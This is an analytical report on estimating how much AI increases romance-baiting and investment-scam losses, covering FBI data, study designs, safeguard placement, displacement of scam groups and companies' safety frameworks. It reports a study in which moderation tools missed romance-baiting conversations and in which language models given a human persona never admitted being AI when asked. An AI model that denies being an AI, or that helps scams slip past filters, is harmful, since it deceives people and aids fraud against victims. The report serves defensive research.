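In the index's scam data, mentions of AI rose about 25-fold after 2022, but many came from victims who had asked a chatbot whether something was a scam. Reports in which AI was part of the scam rose about 13-fold. Even that figure includes scams that use AI only as bait. TRM Labs found that 17% of cryptocurrency scams with active websites claim to sell AI products, and a fake "AI trading" scheme can take someone's money without using any AI.

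Some loss figures vary too much to be useful. Reported losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM Labs warns that the starting figure was very small and that one unusually large report had a big effect.

### What victims tell the FBI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. The first column below gives PPC Land's figures for those complaints, and the second gives the figures for all other complaints, calculated by subtracting the first column from the totals.

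| | Complaints that refer to AI | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22,364 | 986,233 |
| Reported losses | $893 million | $19.98 billion |
| Average loss | $39,900 | $20,300 |

The average loss is about twice as high when a complaint refers to AI. This ratio is no better an estimate of uplift than Chainalysis's 4.5, because the two columns contain different mixes of fraud. Investment scams made up about 71% of the AI-related losses ($632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*), compared with 41% of losses overall, and they may take more from each victim with or without AI.

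iTnews describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but that is stronger than the count allows. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI counted complaints that "contained references" to AI. Someone who suspects a deepfake may be wrong, and someone who spent weeks reading messages drafted by a chatbot may never suspect it. The FBI itself says the figures could be too low.

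The share of complaints that involve AI depends on the denominator. AI-related complaints make up 2.2% of all complaints, but if all of them concerned fraud, they would make up almost 5% of the roughly 453,000 fraud complaints reported in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. INTERPOL has linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa. A gap that large probably has more to do with what each organisation counts than with how African and American criminals work.

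To get from AI use to the losses AI caused, an analyst has to remove what the groups would have stolen anyway:

$$\text{added loss} = L \times a \times \frac{U - 1}{U}$$

Here *L* is the total loss, *a* is the share taken by groups that used AI, and *U* is the realised uplift. Suppose *U* is 1.25. If AI played a part only in the $632 million of investment losses, it added about $126 million. If groups that used AI took 80% of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment scams, AI added about $1.4 billion. The FBI's $632 million figure could therefore be about five times what AI added, or less than half of it.

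For romance-baiting, the analyst also has to decide which complaints to include. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, lists investment fraud separately from "confidence/romance" fraud, which accounted for $929 million in 2025. A victim whose online partner recommended a fake investment could reasonably choose either category.

### Why forums and compounds give different answers

In a March 2026 study, Hughes and colleagues examined criminals' own discussions, using a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. Much of that material predates ChatGPT, which helps show whether AI changed existing trends, but it also means that not all of the posts are about AI.

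They found a lot of interest in AI but very little disruption. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and AI had not noticeably lowered the skill needed to start. Most people who adopted AI used mainstream products rather than models made for crime, and there were encouraging signs that the safeguards on those products worked. AI had its main effects in schemes already highly automated, such as search result manipulation and social media bots, and in some forms of romance scam.

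This seems to conflict with the compound interviews, in which every insider asked about AI reported using it daily. One reason is that the studies cover different people. Many people on the forums trade tools and code, while most workers in a compound write to strangers in languages they may not speak well. A chatbot changes the compound workers' job much more. Trafficked workers also have little reason or opportunity to discuss their work on a hacking forum.

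The studies also measure different things. "Disruption" means a change in how criminals organise their work, who can join and how they make money. A study of disruption might find nothing even if a compound stole 25% more with the same staff and methods. Conversely, universal use of AI can produce no uplift, as in the invented operation when the closers have no time for extra cases.

People on forums may boast about tools that don't work or not mention ones that do, and the interviews can't show what workers would have achieved without AI. But both studies found AI being used in romance scams, so it is sensible to look for a measurable effect there.

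### Designs that could identify a cause

Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before. Other changes in the same period could explain the increase, so a better study would need a comparison group that went through those changes without the same change in AI.

**Staggered adoption.** Groups start using AI at different times, so an analyst can compare the growth of those that have just adopted it with the growth of those that haven't yet. In an invented example, adopters' average takings rise from $200,000 to $300,000 a month, while takings at groups that adopt later rise from $200,000 to $240,000:

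$$\text{uplift} = \frac{300{,}000 / 200{,}000}{240{,}000 / 200{,}000} = 1.25$$

The main threat to the estimate is that groups choose when to adopt AI. A group that buys AI just before a planned expansion would have grown anyway. The analyst can check whether adopters were already growing faster, and whether takings rise just as much after groups buy something unrelated to AI, such as web hosting. If takings do rise as much, groups are probably making these purchases when they expand. Groups that adopted AI long ago make a poor comparison because its effect on them may still be growing.

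The design also needs many groups. If the change in the logarithm of a group's takings between the two periods has a standard deviation of 0.5 for unrelated reasons, detecting an uplift of 1.25 would take about 80 adopters and 80 comparison groups, at the usual 0.05 significance threshold and 80% power.

**Account bans.** When an AI company closes a group's accounts, the group loses access at a time it didn't choose. An investigator who could link the accounts to the group's cryptocurrency wallets could compare the group's income with that of similar groups the company had identified but not yet banned. The company would have to share the date of each ban, and the analyst would have to allow for the weeks between a first message and a payment.

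The main problem with this check is that the group may quickly open new accounts or switch to another model. Suppose losing AI altogether would cut its takings by 20%. If it finds a replacement after a week, its takings for the month fall by only about 5%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. A small drop therefore doesn't show that AI adds little. It may still measure what the company wants to know, which is how much its own model adds over the alternatives a group can find.

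AI models improve in different languages at different times. If a new model is much better at Vietnamese than earlier models, which were already good at Spanish, an analyst can compare the change in losses among Vietnamese speakers with the change among Spanish speakers. The analyst should date the improvement from independent language tests and choose the languages before looking at the losses. This comparison avoids the problem of defining AI use because the analyst doesn't need to know which criminal groups use AI.

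The main threat to the comparison is that groups move workers from one language to another. Suppose losses among Vietnamese speakers rise by $10 million while losses among Spanish speakers fall by $6 million because some workers switched from Spanish to Vietnamese. The comparison would give an effect of $16 million, but total losses rose by only $4 million. The analyst could detect the switch by adding up losses across all the languages a group works in. Complaint data rarely identify the group, so the analyst would need the group's own records or payments traced to its wallets.

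## Using the estimate to choose safeguards and keep it current

The stage where AI helps a criminal group most is not always the best place to intervene. With all three AI improvements in place, the invented operation holds 400 conversations a month and 60 people reach the hand-off. The closers have time for 25 of them, and 12.5 of those pay, up from 10 before AI. The table shows how many would pay under five possible safeguards, and repeats the calculation for a group whose closers can take 60 cases.

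| Safeguard | Payers if closers can take 25 | Payers if closers can take 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 30 |
| Halve the replies | 12.5 | 15 |
| Halve the conversations the group can hold | 12.5 | 15 |
| Undo AI's improvement to trust building | 12.5 | 20 |
| Cut closing capacity by a fifth | 10 | 24 |
| Stop a fifth of payments | 10 | 24 |

In the first column, halving the replies prevents no losses, because 30 people still reach closers who can take only 25. Replies would have to fall by more than 58% to prevent any. Cutting closing capacity by a fifth brings the number of payers back to 10, the same result as removing all the AI, even though the closers don't use AI. If the closers have room for 60 cases, halving either the replies or the conversations prevents the most losses.

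Stopping payments works in both columns because it comes after the limiting stage, as long as the closers can't persuade victims to pay another way.

A safeguard that leaves losses unchanged can still be worthwhile. Halving the replies would save 200 people a month from weeks of false friendship. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging defences against cyberattacks by the costs they impose on the attacker, and a fraud group that earns less per victim may expand more slowly.

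### Who can act at each stage

AI providers can act wherever a group uses their models, so far mostly in the lure and trust-building stages. In 2026, OpenAI banned the Poipet network's accounts and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. OpenAI doesn't know how much the network stole, so it can't say how much theft the ban prevented.

Providers also help potential victims. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for fraud. The estimate compares uses rather than money, and many people who checked a message might never have paid. But an analyst estimating the net effect of a new model should still allow for lower pass rates among targets who can ask a chatbot for advice.

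Messaging and advertising platforms can act on the lure and targeting. In March 2026, Meta (2026) reported disabling over 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres in a joint operation with the FBI, Thai police and other agencies, and contributing to 21 arrests. Replacing all those accounts would cost $10.5 million to $15 million, even if each had needed identity documents at the $70 to $100 that insiders reported. That is about 0.1% of the $12.5 billion that Americans reportedly lost to Southeast Asian groups in 2025.

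Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) comes closer to measuring an effect, stating that reports of scam advertisements fell by more than half in 15 months. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users gave up reporting them. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* describes an internal finding that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid user reports in 2023. It also says that in early 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, though Meta said this was not a hard limit. Losses from scams that began on a platform would be a better measure than reports. Horwitz and Tham, writing for Reuters, cite a British regulator's finding that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023.

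Banks and crypto exchanges can delay, question or refuse payments at conversion, and freeze money at cash-out. They also report suspicious activity to FinCEN, but FinCEN's totals don't show how much money the banks and exchanges stopped. Governments can also seize money. IANS's *Chinese scam networks shift operations from Cambodia to Madagascar amid crackdown* (2026) reports that US authorities seized about $52 million in cryptocurrency in one day, in an investigation that broke up 13 compounds in Madagascar. That is about a day and a half of reported American losses to Southeast Asian groups.

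Police can act on every stage at once by closing a compound. Cambodia began a large crackdown in July 2025 and, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026), said in August 2026 that no compounds remained. Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026) disputes claims like this, having found evidence of state intervention at only 24 of the 86 compounds it had identified by April. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) compares the 86 with 53 a year earlier, but Amnesty describes the other 33 as newly identified, so the higher count does not necessarily mean the industry grew.

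Mark Taylor, a trafficking consultant who formerly worked for the US aid agency in Cambodia, criticised the authorities for arresting forced labourers while leaving most of the bosses alone (Le, 2026, *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*). In the invented operation, a raid that removed half the junior workers but no closers would leave losses unchanged.

### What the safety filters missed

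Gressel and colleagues tested whether three companies' moderation tools could recognise romance-baiting. They could not ethically send victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations based on a scammers' playbook. Three human experts checked 40% of them. The conversations covered first contact and trust building but stopped before anyone took money. If a tool flagged any message, the researchers counted the whole conversation as flagged.

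| Type of conversation | Flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API | Flagged by Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

None of the tools correctly detected any romance-baiting conversations. Every flag in the third row was a mistake, such as labelling a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The 18.8% may reflect the length of the conversations, since with about 280 messages in each, one error per 1,300 messages would produce it.

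The result is stronger evidence about these tools than about filters in general. OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly check for abusive language, and they missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard 3 can detect fraud when a message contains a threat or a demand for money, but the romance-baiting conversations contained neither.

Asking the other person whether they are an AI is no safer. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona and asked them 300 times in total, using five questions, whether they were AI. The models never admitted that they were.

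### Signals from accounts and other companies

A scammer and a friend can send the same message about someone's day, but differences appear over time, for example when a new acquaintance quickly becomes intimate and then starts talking about investments. Gressel and colleagues therefore recommend detectors that follow a whole conversation. But if a human closer takes over before the request for money, the AI provider may never see the most revealing part of the conversation.

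Looking at all of an account's conversations together can make even a weak detector useful. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, every account has 20 conversations, and the detector flags 30% of scam conversations and 1% of ordinary ones.

| Rule | Scams caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flag each suspicious conversation | 30% of conversations | 0.3% |
| Flag accounts with three or more suspicious conversations | 96% of accounts | 9% |

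The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but a romance novelist might trigger it repeatedly, so a person should review an account before the company bans it. The reviewer may also find evidence that appears only across several conversations, such as one account writing as several personas or keeping records of workers' debts.

Information from another company can help even more. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared further signals with other companies and the authorities. A messaging service may see an account contacting hundreds of strangers, while an AI provider may see someone drafting the messages. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes Southeast Asian syndicates that attract targets with posts about an appealing lifestyle, then move them to private messages and other services, so one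 platform often sees only part of a case.

If half the accounts a lead pointed to belonged to scammers, over 99% of those the three-conversation rule flagged would be scammers' accounts. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it found through WhatsApp's lead, so the benefit in that case is unknown.

### Displacement

A group may respond to a safeguard by changing its tools, its methods or its location. A simple estimate of the loss a safeguard prevents is:

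$$\text{loss avoided} = \text{monthly reduction} \times \text{months until recovery} \times (1 - \text{share displaced})$$

The displaced share is the part of the prevented loss that other groups take instead. In the invented operation, removing a fifth of closing capacity and removing all the AI would each reduce losses by $50,000 a month. If the group needs four months to replace the closers and other groups take half of the prevented loss, removing the closers prevents a net $100,000 in losses. If the group finds another AI model within a week, removing the AI prevents at most about $12,500.

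The short recovery time for AI is realistic. OpenAI says scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, with some changes to avoid detection. In its full October 2025 report, OpenAI adds that the malicious users it bans increasingly seem to use several models. A ban would disrupt an operation for longer if other providers acted on the same information.

Groups can also change their methods. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes action against more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to attract responses and find targets for gift-card fraud. A limit on messages to strangers would do little against this method, because the targets respond to a post. It's unclear from the published summary whether the network had switched from another method.

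Movement between countries is easier to document. In October 2026, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners over romance scams run from a hotel the group had rented since June. Le reports that their equipment and data had come from Cambodia. A Vietnamese investigator, Ngo Minh Hieu, told Le that someone could start a 15-person operation there for less than $4,000, because laundering, scripts and databases are for sale. At that price, closing one small site may do little lasting damage, but stopping a launderer could affect many groups.

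However, the crackdown did not cause every new site. Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* documents Chinese-speaking syndicates in 45 countries since 2010 and warns against treating their spread as recent. Amerhauser and Goodwin's *A World of Deceit* (2026) also describes scam centres in prisons, flats and small offices, which an analyst who counts only compounds would miss. To measure displacement, an analyst needs to know which sites existed before the raids and which people or equipment moved.

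### The effect on coerced workers

A raid can free people from violence and still leave them in danger. *Cambodia's crackdown on cyberscams leaves workers stranded* (Mahtani, 2026) reports that Cambodian officials say they have freed some 200,000 workers. Many had no money or passport. NPR's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026) reports that the government charged them $10 for each day they had overstayed their visas, or $3,650 for a year. The only shelter available to trafficking victims was full, with hundreds waiting. Amnesty International judged that all 73 survivors it interviewed were trafficking victims, but none had been officially recognized as one.

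This also affects future fraud. Taylor told Le that scam bosses were trying to recruit stranded workers who already had the necessary skills, and that some of these workers were considering it because their situation was so bad. Ugandan survivors described people who had returned home, struggled with debt and then taken scam jobs in Madagascar. A new group that hires experienced workers avoids weeks of training. Waiving fines and paying for flights home could therefore protect workers and slow scam groups' recovery, though nobody has measured the second effect.

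Restrictions on AI may also affect the workers inside a compound. If a group loses its translation and drafting tools but managers keep the same quotas, workers may have to work longer hours or face more punishment. An analyst comparing safeguards should report these effects separately from victims' losses, since a fall in those losses could hide them.

### Whether safety frameworks cover fraud

AI companies publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would make them add safeguards or delay a release. One of the catastrophic outcomes in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" from long-form fraud, extortion and scams, such as pig butchering. If a model could substantially contribute to a large increase in such scams, at much lower cost or in much less time than without frontier AI, Meta says it will release the model only with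 safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The threshold has no dollar amount, and "substantially contribute" is open to interpretation. Its two examples of dangerous capabilities are moving money through chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of realistic profiles, both with little human involvement. Moving money this way would ease a limit at the cash-out stage, while running the profiles would ease one at the lure stage. The scenario also mentions grooming, so a model that was good only at building trust could qualify. Meta would still have to decide whether other stages prevented that ability from increasing losses.

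OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has no category for fraud. It covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical agents, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The manipulation category focuses on political influence, and OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, none of which is fraud.

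OpenAI's definition of severe harm also suits fraud poorly. Its examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If each of the 260 junior workers in the Myanmar division met the $10,000 monthly target at Akshit's compound, the group would take about $31 million a year from many separate victims. Hundreds of such groups could cause enormous losses without any one incident coming close to $1 billion. OpenAI does ban accounts for fraud, but that happens after a model's release and doesn't require the company to estimate the model's uplift first.

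### When to reopen an estimate

An estimate should list the events that would make it out of date, and someone should be responsible for checking them.

| Event | Possible sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-off disappears | The same worker or software handles a target from first message to payment | Merge the stages and measure their combined pass rate and capacity |
| AI takes over conversion | Software asks for the money, or groups stop recruiting closers | Replace the closers' capacity and pass rate with the AI's |
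| AI becomes cheaper than a worker per successful hand-off | Groups keep the same number of conversations with fewer workers | Change trust building from assistance to substitution |
| The limiting stage moves | Queues, hiring or prices shift to another stage | Compare the safeguards again |

AI could take over conversion before it was as good as human closers. In the invented operation, 60 people reach the hand-off, but the closers can take only 25, half of whom pay. If software took all 60, losses would rise once more than 21% of them paid. If the closers kept their 25 cases and software took the other 35, any payment the software obtained would add to total losses. An analyst should therefore watch for groups using AI on the cases their closers turn away.

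AI can become competitive when wages rise as well as when its own price falls. Le reports that willing applicants increasingly fill jobs that trafficked workers used to do. If these applicants cost $1,600 a month instead of $800, the price at which an AI reply competes with a worker's rises from 4.4 to 8.9 cents. If AI prices also fall 13-fold a year, they nearly halve every three months, so a yearly check would be too infrequent.

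The move to smaller sites may already have removed some hand-offs. In a 15-person group in a rented hotel, each worker may do every job, as Akshit did, with no separate closers. An analyst should find out who asks for the money in such a group before applying the estimate for the 300-person organisation to it.
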